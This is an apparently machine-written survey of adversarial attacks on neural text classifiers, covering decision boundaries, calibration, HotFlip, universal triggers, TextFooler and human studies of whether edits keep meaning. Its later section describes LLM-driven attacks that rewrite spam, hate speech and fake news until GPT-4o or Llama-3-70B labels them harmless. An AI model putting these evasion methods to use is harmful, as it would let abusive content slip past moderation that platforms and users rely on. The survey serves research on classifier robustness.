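# Using adversarial inputs to probe the decision boundaries of neural text models

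## Text classifiers, confidence and decision boundaries

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or praise or complaint. Most text classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they learn in millions or billions of numerical weights. Nobody can read these weights as rules, so one way to find out what a network has learned is to give it adversarial inputs, which are texts designed to mislead it. Swapping one harmless word may change the label from praise to complaint, or a sentence may keep its label after edits have made it meaningless. Either result shows a difference between how the network and a human reader judge the text. Researchers use adversarial inputs to probe the network's decision boundary, the set of points where its label changes.

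Three tasks recur in the experiments.

- In sentiment classification, the model decides whether a text, often a film review, is positive or negative.
- In textual entailment, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral); the usual dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI.
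- In reading comprehension, the model gets a paragraph and a question and answers by picking out a span of words in the paragraph; the usual dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset.

### From a sentence to a label

The network first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks each token up in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of some hundreds of numbers. Further layers combine the embeddings into a single vector h for the whole text, and a last linear layer computes one score per label, zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ come from training. These scores (the usual name is logits) can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

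pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose an entailment model gives a score of 2 to entailment, 1 to neutral and 0 to contradiction. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's answer is the label with the highest probability, here entailment, and its confidence is that probability, 0.67.

The last layer of a large language model scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, instead of giving one score per label. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) describes how to use such a model as a classifier: the user puts some labelled examples into the prompt, adds the new text, and compares the probabilities of the possible labels as continuations. This takes one pass through the model if the labels differ in their first token, but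 labels such as "card_arrived" and "card_declined" start the same way, so the program has to follow a tree of tokens through several passes. Once it has the label probabilities, the arithmetic is the same as for any other classifier.

### Where the answer changes

The boundary between labels i and j is the set of inputs on which their scores are equal, zᵢ = zⱼ. With three or more labels, the tied scores must also be the highest, since a tie for second place has no effect on the answer. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its definition. Two labels tie for the highest score on the boundary, so confidence there is never above one half. The boundary is flat in the space of the vector h, because the tie is a linear equation, (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0. But the layers that compute h are not linear, so the same boundary can be very crooked in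 the input space.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define the decision boundary in terms of inputs. A point lies on the boundary between classes i and j if, within any distance of it, however small, there is another point that switches the prediction between the two. This definition suits images, where a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount. Applied literally to sentences, it leaves no boundary, because every other text differs from "The soup was cold" by at least one character, and no text closer than that exists to switch the prediction.

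Embeddings, unlike sentences, form a continuous space. Somewhere between the vectors for "cold" and "warm", a classifier may score two classes equally, but the intermediate points are not words. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) proposed training on slightly shifted embeddings. It acknowledged that these do not correspond to words, so the method was not meant as a defence against an attacker, who can only enter text. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) adds that such shifts are also hard to interpret for the same reason.

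Real texts are isolated points in this space, and they almost never produce the exact tie between labels that would place them on the boundary. Researchers can, however, find two neighbouring texts with different labels. For text, the decision boundary in practice means the boundary that runs somewhere between such a pair.

Distance also needs to be adjusted for text. Image research usually measures robustness by the size of the smallest change that flips the label, as defined in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019). *DeepFool* (2015) is a well-known method for estimating that change. According to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), text is harder because it is unclear how far apart two sentences are, and because one cannot take a gradient (the direction in which a small change moves the output fastest) with respect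 to a discrete word. The common way to measure the distance between texts is to count edits. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) offers edit distance, the smallest number of editing operations that turn one text into the other. The operations may act on characters or whole words.

Edit counts are an exact but coarse measure of the distance between texts. A ten-word sentence with a vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 300,000 neighbours at one substitution and about 40 billion at two, so nobody checks them all. Edit counts are also a poor guide to meaning, because inserting "not" is a single edit, while a faithful paraphrase may take a dozen. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) makes a related comparison between images and text. People usually cannot see a small change to pixels, and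 it doesn't affect their judgement of the picture. They can see a changed word, a spelling checker may undo it, and it may alter what the sentence says. Every experiment on text therefore needs separate evidence, usually from human readers, that the meaning survived.

The boundary becomes unmanageable when the labels are whole generated answers. Liang and colleagues extend their definition to this case by placing a prompt on the boundary when its two most probable output sequences are equally probable. For an eight-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, they estimate about 10^169,790 regions. Experiments with a short list of labels avoid this problem.

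### How sure the model is

Confidence looks only at the top label. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all labels are equal, which for three labels is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Two intermediate cases come from a single SNLI item in Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their model labelled a hypothesis about two men dancing "contradiction" with confidence 0.977. After the researchers had deleted every word of the hypothesis except "dancing", the label was the same and the confidence was 0.706. If the other two labels share the remainder evenly, the figures are these:

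| Top probability | Each other label | Entropy (nats) | Lead of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.977 | 0.0115 | 0.13 | 4.4 |
| 0.706 | 0.147 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 | 0 |

In the first row, the top label contributes −0.977 ln 0.977, about 0.023, and each of the others contributes about 0.051. The calculation assumes that the other labels split the remaining probability evenly, which gives the highest possible entropy for each top probability. If one rival label took the whole remainder, the first two entropies would be 0.11 and 0.61. In both cases, the modest-looking drop in confidence from 0.977 to 0.706 raises entropy several-fold.

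High entropy does not mean that an input is close to the boundary. If two of three labels have probability 0.5 each, the input lies exactly on the boundary, but its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This is less than the 0.81 nats of the second row, where one label is well ahead. The lead in score also does not determine how many edits it takes to change the label. A model can be 97.7% confident in its label for a sentence that is one word away from a different label, and much of the research on adversarial text consists of finding such sentences.

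Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were more accurate than older ones but overconfident. They suggested that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one image experiment, test error fell from 29% to 27% over part of training while the quality of the probabilities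 got worse.

Since 2017, the calibration of text models has not changed steadily in one direction. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two networks pre-trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. On SNLI their calibration errors were low, at 2.54 and 1.93 percentage points respectively. The errors rose to 7.03 and 3.62 on MNLI, a collection of the same kind of problem from other genres of writing, which the models had not seen in training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested large language models that had been pre-trained but not yet taught to follow instructions, and found that all of them were well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning. The paper's explanation fits the mechanism described in 2017. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on unseen text starts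 to rise, while people who train classifiers watch the error rate and often continue past that point.

Later training undoes much of this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that instruction tuning and training on human preferences significantly degrade calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that Mistral-Nemo-12B's calibration error on factual questions rose from 0.017 before such training to 0.264 after. Classification has the same problem on a smaller scale. Dhar and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, on classification tasks with randomly chosen examples in the prompt. They measured an average calibration error of 12.2 points, which their correction reduced to 4.5. Overconfidence is therefore still a problem, though its cause has changed since 2017.

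Temperature scaling, the simplest way to correct a model's confidence, does not move its decision boundary. It divides all the scores by one positive number before the softmax. The order of the scores stays the same, so the predicted label cannot change, as *SupportCal* (2026) notes. Dividing by 2 lowers the 0.977 in the first row to 0.82 and leaves the boundary where it was. A change in a model's confidence alone is therefore not evidence that its boundary has moved.

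Good calibration also doesn't prevent high confidence on nonsense. Calibration error is an average over a test set, and ordinary test sets contain no gibberish, so a model with an error near zero could still assign 0.99 confidence to a label for a string of random words. Researchers look at the entropy of the model's predictions on such inputs instead, because the inputs have no correct label to compare the confidence with.

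### Two failures and two kinds of input

A model's decision boundary can be in the wrong place in two ways, and one model can easily have both problems on different inputs. Oversensitivity means that the prediction changes although the meaning relevant to the task has not. For example, a sentiment model labels "A charming film with a clever script" positive but "A charming movie with a clever script" negative, so its boundary separates two sentences that a reader would put in the same class. Undersensitivity means that the prediction stays the same although the relevant meaning has changed or gone. A model with this problem labels both "I would recommend this hotel to anyone" and "I would recommend this hotel to nobody" positive, because it has no boundary between them where a reader would draw one.

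A second distinction is between adversarial and rubbish examples. An adversarial example is an input built to make a model err, usually by slightly changing an ordinary input. It has a correct label that the model misses. The sentence about recommending the hotel to nobody, for example, is plainly negative. A rubbish example, such as "to hotel the the", fits no label to a human reader, but a model might still classify it confidently. Developers can train a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, which is called adversarial training. Since rubbish examples have no correct label, developers can instead use entropy regularization, which rewards the model for spreading its probabilities across the labels on these inputs.

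Both kinds of input come from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and showed that many also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. If every pixel changes slightly in the direction set by its weight, thousands of negligible effects add up to a large one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) weakened that explanation by measuring more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in random directions, and theoretical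 work continues in papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The idea of a rubbish class is older than these papers, but text researchers adopted the version given by Goodfellow and colleagues, including the preference for a high-entropy output. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed pure noise to a network for handwritten digits, it assigned more than half the probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those mistakes. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved patterns that no person could recognize but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence. They then retrained digit networks with such patterns as a separate class, but new patterns still fooled the networks, even after many rounds of retraining.

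The method for finding such inputs depends on how much of the model the experimenter can see. Xu and colleagues distinguish white-box access, in which the attacker has the network's weights and gradients, from black-box access, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Feng and colleagues explain that, with gradients, a single forward and backward pass is enough to estimate how much each word in a sentence matters to the prediction. Without gradients, the experimenter has to resubmit the sentence once for every word, leaving that word out. Commercial language models usually allow only black-box access, and the outputs they return vary. Dhar and colleagues could get token log-probabilities from Gemini-2.5-Flash but could not see its internal states. If a service returns only the chosen label, the experimenter learns which side of the boundary a text is on, but not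 by what margin.

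## Small edits that change the label

When a small edit changes a classifier's label, the decision boundary lies between the original text and the edited one. Finding such edits by trial and error is slow because most substitutions either leave the label unchanged or turn the sentence into nonsense. Experimenters with white-box access can use the gradient to estimate which substitution will increase the model's loss most, while those with black-box access have to submit altered texts and observe how the outputs change.

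### Estimating a swap from the gradient

The standard gradient method for text is HotFlip, which Javid Ebrahimi and three colleagues published in 2018. Because words are discrete, HotFlip takes the gradient with respect to a word's embedding and uses it to estimate the effect of swapping the word before testing the swap.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and let L = −ln p be its loss. The loss is near zero when the model is confidently right and grows as p falls, so the attacker wants to raise it. Suppose word a stands at position i. The gradient of L with respect to the embedding at that position, written g, has one entry for each number in the embedding. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Replacing a with another word b moves the embedding at position i from e_a to e_b and leaves every other position alone. A first-order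 Taylor expansion treats the loss as a straight slope around the starting point, which gives

L(after) ≈ L(before) + (e_b − e_a) · g

The estimated change in the loss is therefore (e_b − e_a) · g. Once the program has computed g, each candidate word requires one dot product instead of a run of the model. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) scored whole vocabularies this way, using less computation than a single forward pass through any of their models.

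A toy model classifies the text "The acting was fine", whose correct label is positive. Each word's embedding has two numbers. The first three words stay fixed, so the positive score's lead over the negative score depends only on the last word's embedding, (x, y). This lead is s = x² + y − 1. With two labels, the softmax gives a confidence in the positive label of p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). The embedding of "fine" is (1, 1), so the lead is 1, the confidence is 0.731 and the loss, −ln p, is 0.313.

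At this point the gradient of the lead is (2x, 1) = (2, 1). The loss falls as the lead grows, at the rate 1 − p = 0.269, so g = −0.269 × (2, 1) = (−0.538, −0.269). Three candidate words then have these figures:

| Replacement | Embedding | e_b − e_a | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss | New probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid | (−2, 1) | (−3, 0) | +1.61 | −0.30 | 0.98 |
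| adequate | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | +0.81 | +1.00 | 0.27 |
| decent | (1, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | +0.13 | +0.16 | 0.62 |

The estimate ranks "solid" first, but it is the worst of the three choices. The gradient at x = 1 reflects only the initial decrease in x² as x moves left. Past x = 0, x² rises again, and at x = −2 the model's confidence in the positive label is higher than it was before the swap. The word that flips the label is "adequate", whose estimated effect is half that of "solid".

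The error of a first-order estimate grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Someone attacking an image classifier can keep that distance tiny by changing each pixel a little, but a text attacker has to jump to the embedding of another word. In practice, attackers use the estimate to make a shortlist. Wallace and colleagues took the best-scoring candidates for each position (20, for example), ran the model on them and kept the ones with the best actual loss. A longer shortlist greatly improved their attack on a sentiment model. In the toy case, a shortlist of two would have been enough to find "adequate". An attacker who wants to change several words also has to recompute the gradient after each swap, since it changes with the input.

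The formula does not account for meaning. "Awful" might raise the loss more than any word in the table, but it would also change the correct label to "negative", so a model that gave that answer would be right. Word swaps therefore need a separate filter for meaning, whether they are chosen by gradient or found by search.

### One phrase for every input

HotFlip looks for an edit that works on one sentence. Wallace and colleagues adapted it to look for a universal trigger, a short fixed string of tokens that pushes the model towards a chosen label when it stands in front of any text from a dataset. The trigger t should minimize the average loss over all texts x:

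minimize over t: E_x [ L(target label, f(t; x)) ]

Here f(t; x) is the model's output for the trigger followed by the text, and E_x is the average over texts. The loss now measures error relative to the wrong label that the attacker wants, so a lower loss means a more successful attack.

The search starts by placing a placeholder trigger, such as "the the the", in front of each text in a batch of, say, positive film reviews. At each trigger position, the program computes the gradient of the loss for the label "negative" and averages it over the batch to get g. It then replaces the current token, whose embedding is e_a, with the token whose embedding e_b gives the lowest value of (e_b − e_a) · g. It repeats this on further batches until the trigger stops changing.

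For sentiment classification, Wallace and colleagues kept obvious sentiment words such as "amazing" out of the trigger. The search against a recurrent network returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the network's accuracy on positive examples from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut its accuracy on negative examples from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. On positive examples, it fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

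Adding the word "nobody" to the front of every hypothesis in SNLI's entailment pairs made three models misclassify almost all of the pairs. ESIM's accuracy on them fell from 89.49% to 0.03%. Decomposable Attention, which has a different architecture, fell from 89.46% to 0.15% and labelled 99.43% of the pairs "contradiction". A third model, which combined Decomposable Attention with other embeddings, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%, even though the search for the word had never used its gradients.

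"Nobody" is an awkward example because a reader who sees it in front of a hypothesis may take it as a denial, which would make "contradiction" a reasonable answer. But "championship" doesn't negate anything, and when it was added, ESIM classified only 0.83% of the entailment pairs correctly and Decomposable Attention only 0.06%.

Wallace and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. Earlier researchers had shown that some words in SNLI hypotheses occur much more often with one label than with the others. The usual measure of such a link is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

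PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when a word and a label occur together as often as they would by chance. Suppose contradictions make up a third of all pairs, but nine tenths of the pairs whose hypothesis contains a certain word. The PMI of that word with contradiction is then ln(0.9 / 0.333), or 0.99. When Wallace and colleagues ranked the hypothesis words by PMI with each label, their triggers clustered near the top of the lists, and "nobody" came first.

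They also ran the test in reverse, which is the stronger evidence. They took the words with the highest PMI for contradiction straight from the dataset, without a gradient search, and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. "No", "tv" and "naked" lowered the accuracy of Decomposable Attention to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%. Word counts from the training set were enough to predict where the model would fail. The model had learned to associate certain words with certain labels, and one such word could outweigh everything else in the pair. Shared training data would also explain why a trigger found on two networks worked on a third.

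Contradiction pairs were much harder to flip, with average accuracy losses of 8 to 19 percentage points across the three models, and triggers mostly failed to turn other labels into entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect, but did not directly test, that these models lean towards entailment when premise and hypothesis share many words. A fixed trigger cannot exploit this because it cannot repeat the words of each new premise. Word counts explained less in reading comprehension, where triggers assembled from the words most associated with each question type did only slightly better than the planted answer alone.

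The 2019 triggers are crude attacks. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a paper with a similar title, points out that strings like "zoning tapping fiennes" are ungrammatical and that simple heuristics can detect them, and sets out to generate natural-sounding triggers instead. This weakness matters less for studying a model, since a trigger can expose a regularity in the training data even if a filter would catch it.

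### Searching from the outputs alone

Without gradients, experimenters have to find their edits by search. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, sorted 16 published attacks into one scheme and built a software library around it. An attack in this scheme has four components:

- The goal defines which output counts as success, such as any wrong label or one particular wrong label.
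- The allowed edits (the library's name for them is transformations) generate candidate texts, for example by replacing a word with a thesaurus entry or a letter with a lookalike.
- The constraints throw out candidates that depart too far from the original, for example because the grammar breaks or because the new word is too far from the old one in embedding space.
- The search method determines which edits to try first and which to keep.

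Gradient attacks also fit the scheme. The library's version of HotFlip uses the gradient to propose word swaps, tracks several partly edited texts at once, and requires each new word to be similar to the old one and have the same part of speech. Input reduction, which deletes words while the label stays the same, has a different goal but orders its deletions the way many label-flipping attacks order their edits.

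The search method matters because the number of possible variants grows exponentially with sentence length. If each word in a ten-word sentence has 50 possible synonyms, the sentence has 51^10 variants, or about 10^17. A greedy search, which settles one word before moving to the next, needs at most a few hundred queries.

TextFooler is the best-known greedy attack. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* for attackers who see only a model's labels and confidence scores.

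1. The program deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion flips the label, it adds the rise in the new label's probability. Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.99. A word whose deletion lowers this to 0.60 scores 0.39, while a word whose deletion lowers it to 0.30 and so flips the label scores 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.38.
2. It sorts the words by this score and removes function words such as "the" from the list.
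3. For the word at the top, it collects up to 50 synonyms whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.) The embeddings come from a special set in which synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart.
4. It drops the candidates that belong to another part of speech. It puts each remaining one into the sentence and uses a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to check that the new sentence is still similar enough to the old one.
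5. It submits the surviving sentences to the model. If any of them flips the label, it returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

The attack fails if the list runs out before the label changes. Jin and colleagues ran it on 1,000 test examples per dataset. The table gives the results for BERT, their strongest target, on film reviews (single sentences from the MR collection and whole reviews from IMDB), Yelp business reviews, news topics and fake-news detection.

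| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Older networks did even worse. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to 0.0% after changes to 3.5% of the words, or seven or eight words in a review of average length. For BERT on the MR sentences, the 16.7% of words changed is about three words out of 20.

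The number of edits a search needs to change the label is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. A greedy search keeps every swap it makes, so it may miss a smaller set of swaps that would also change the label. A failed search is weaker evidence, because an untried combination might have worked. Other methods start with a heavily altered text that already has a different label and move along the boundary towards the original.

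The TextAttack paper illustrates TextFooler with a one-word substitution. A BERT sentiment model labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", the model labelled the sentence negative with confidence that rounds to 100%.

### Whether the edits keep the meaning

"Perfect" and "spotless" are fair synonyms in that sentence. If most of TextFooler's swaps were as good, the table above would measure oversensitivity. Jin and colleagues thought most of the swaps were that good. They took 100 sentences from each of two tasks, had two native speakers judge each one, and concluded that the altered texts were grammatical, similar in meaning to the originals, and still easy for people to classify correctly.

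In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, several members of the TextAttack team (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) looked more closely at whether such edits preserve meaning. They tested TextFooler and an older attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which evolves a population of altered texts with a genetic algorithm. For each combination of attack and dataset, they randomly sampled 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings per example from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers saw the two texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

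Morris and colleagues required an average rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Workers also had to guess whether single MR sentences were real or altered by a computer, and they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

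The wording of the question probably explains some of the disagreement with earlier surveys, which mostly asked whether two texts were "similar". People tend to say yes when two sentences share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. One of TextFooler's edits turned "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which keeps much of the sentence's wording but loses the praise.

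Some of the flips weren't model errors. In another example, the original review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT labelled it negative. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT switched to positive with 99.8% confidence. Many readers would also find the new sentence kinder to the film. Such a pair does locate the model's boundary, but the boundary may be in the right place. Using the pair for adversarial training would also be harmful, because the new sentence would be added with a label that no longer fits. Morris and colleagues note that an edit can also keep the meaning of a passage but change its correct label. Changing "why" to "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell modern from early modern English.

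*Elephant in the Room* (2020) reached a similar conclusion in a separate evaluation of several attacks. Most fooled their target classifiers, but the edits often made the language unnatural and did not properly preserve the original label.

Morris and colleagues then asked how many attacks would succeed if the constraints matched human judgement. They asked workers whether swapping one word for another would generally keep a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum cosine similarity between words at 0.9. (Jin and colleagues give 0.7 for TextFooler in their paper, while Morris and colleagues report that it applied 0.5.) Next they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, had people rate 100 from each, and chose 0.98, the level at which people agreed on average that the meaning had survived. They also added the grammar checker to the constraints but left the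 search unchanged.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original constraints | Meaning rating, strict constraints | Attacks that succeed, original | Attacks that succeed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

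The success rates count only texts that the model originally classified correctly. On MR, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, which is a success rate of 86.6% (74.5/86.0). The same calculation reproduces the IMDB and Yelp figures.

Most of the original successes therefore came from edits that would not have met the stricter standard. Morris and colleagues removed the constraints one at a time and found that loose synonyms had been the main source of label flips. Success on IMDB went back up to 87.1% without the word-similarity limit, to 45.0% without the sentence-similarity limit, and to only 15.0% without the grammar checker.

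The same approach settled which of the two attacks had the more successful search method. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack, which suggested that greedy search was better. When both searches ran on the MR sentences under equal constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's own rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler's advantage had come from its more lenient rules. However, the genetic search needed about 4,432 queries per text under the strict rules, compared with 27 for the greedy search.

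Success rates from different papers are thus hard to compare unless the constraints match. The strict figures also have weaknesses. A word-similarity limit of 0.9 excludes some good substitutions, and the search covers only synonyms, so it cannot find a paraphrase that rearranges the sentence. Human ratings are also noisy. In the first study, on average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer for a given pair. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to this type of attack when the meaning really stays the same, and leave open how well BERT would handle careful paraphrases.

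Even so, a success rate of about one in ten on short reviews is not small for edits that people accept. One of the surviving examples is a review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. BERT labelled it negative, but changing "film" to "films" switched the label to positive. This is clearly oversensitivity, because the edit only makes a noun plural and doesn't depend on whether two words are synonyms.

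Morris and colleagues also printed ten attempts on MR sentences, chosen at random, with BERT's confidence before and after. TextFooler flipped nine of them. Before the attack, BERT's confidence was above 99% for seven of the nine. Afterwards, its confidence in the new label was below 66% for seven of the nine, and the lowest was 50.4%. The program stops as soon as the label changes, so the resulting texts tend to lie just beyond the boundary. The exceptions were "hardly" to "just" and "perfect" to "spotless", where changing one word moved the text far past the boundary. With the strict constraints, only one of the ten attempts succeeded, and BERT's confidence on the original sentence was just 60.8%, so it started close to the boundary.

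### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Since these experiments, large language models have taken over much of the classification that once required a specially trained network, and they can also write the altered texts. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) used them for both. Its targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B, both from 2024. Each model received a prompt describing the task, which was to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments or fake news, and answered with a label. Every attack was meant to get a harmful text labeled harmless.

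Dynamic Deceptor, the more elaborate of the two methods, uses language models in several roles. One model explains why the target probably assigned its label. Another turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite, a third carries them out, and a fourth scores how similar the new text is to the old one. If the label has not changed or the similarity is too low, the results feed into another round, up to a limit of eight. The simpler method, Static Deceptor, leaves out the explanation and the tailored instructions, and the rewriting model's only feedback is whether its last attempt worked. Both methods need only the target's label. TextFooler could not run with labels alone, because it ranks words by changes in the target's confidence.

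The table shows the percentage of successful attacks among texts that the target had first classified correctly.

| Task | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam by text message | 63.5 | 74.0 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Spam, second dataset | 61.3 | 75.4 | 47.4 | 44.1 |
| Hate speech | 98.9 | 89.7 | 96.8 | 92.0 |
| Toxic comments | 86.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
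| Fake news | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.5 | 63.1 |

In these runs, the same model wrote the texts and classified them. When GPT-4o wrote the texts and Llama-3-70B classified them instead, Dynamic Deceptor succeeded in 47.8% to 93.1% of cases, depending on the task. Sultana and colleagues also submitted the successful texts to classifiers that had played no part in the attack, and between 68% and 100% of the texts worked on those classifiers too.

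Edits chosen without using the target model's outputs succeed much less often. Sultana and colleagues ran an earlier method, PromptAttack, in which a language model follows fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase. It succeeded in at most 1.2% of cases on either model. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, found the same in a small test on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that they had trained to recognize spam. They took a few spam messages, replaced some letters with digits, inserted spaces and added a polite closing phrase, without checking the model's outputs as they went. None of the labels changed from spam to legitimate. A classifier that withstands a fixed list of edits may still have a nearby boundary that the list missed.

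The high success rates of the Deceptor attacks raise the question of whether the altered texts kept their meaning, even more than TextFooler did. A language model judged the similarity, but when Sultana and colleagues read the texts themselves, they found that the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments were less aggressive than the originals. Links and phone numbers in spam were often replaced with placeholders. In the fake-news task, the attacking model sometimes inserted a fictional scenario and still received a high similarity score. Some of Static Deceptor's texts against Llama-3-70B contained only fragments of the original message, which may explain why it did better than the more elaborate method on spam.

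If a rewrite removes the hate from a hateful message, a classifier that then labels it harmless is correct. The 98.9% figure for hate speech is therefore an upper limit on the model's errors, and we can't tell how much it overstates them without ratings like those Morris and colleagues collected. The spam figures seem more reliable because a message can be heavily reworded and still be an unwanted advertisement, though this argument is weaker when the rewrite drops the message's link.

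*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a word-swapping successor to the genetic attack of 2018. Each member of its population is a list of replacements for particular positions in the text. In every generation, the program favours the lists that bring the model closest to a wrong label and mixes pairs of them, taking each replacement with a probability of one half. It then adds a replacement at a random position, choosing a word that suits the four words on either side and moves the prediction furthest. It stops when the label flips.

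On MR sentences, GAversary reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network from 76.8% to 5.8% and that of BERT from 84.2% to 19.5%. Two earlier attacks in the same experiment, BAE and A2T, reduced BERT's accuracy to 36.5% and 59.8%. On AG's News, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy less, from 95.1% to 73.2%, while BAE reduced it to 81.6% and A2T to 82.9%. But GAversary also changed more words when attacking BERT on MR sentences, 20.7% compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T, and it does not constrain part of speech or sentence similarity.

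The comparison did not include TextFooler, which in 2019 had reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on MR and 12.5% on AG's News, lower than GAversary did on either dataset. The two experiments used different settings, so this does not prove that the older attack is stronger, but the newer figures do not show that BERT has become easier to fool. Singh and colleagues measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and GAversary's texts against BERT averaged 0.84 on MR. TextFooler had used the same encoder to filter the texts that people later rated at 3.28 out of 5, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that the meaning survived.

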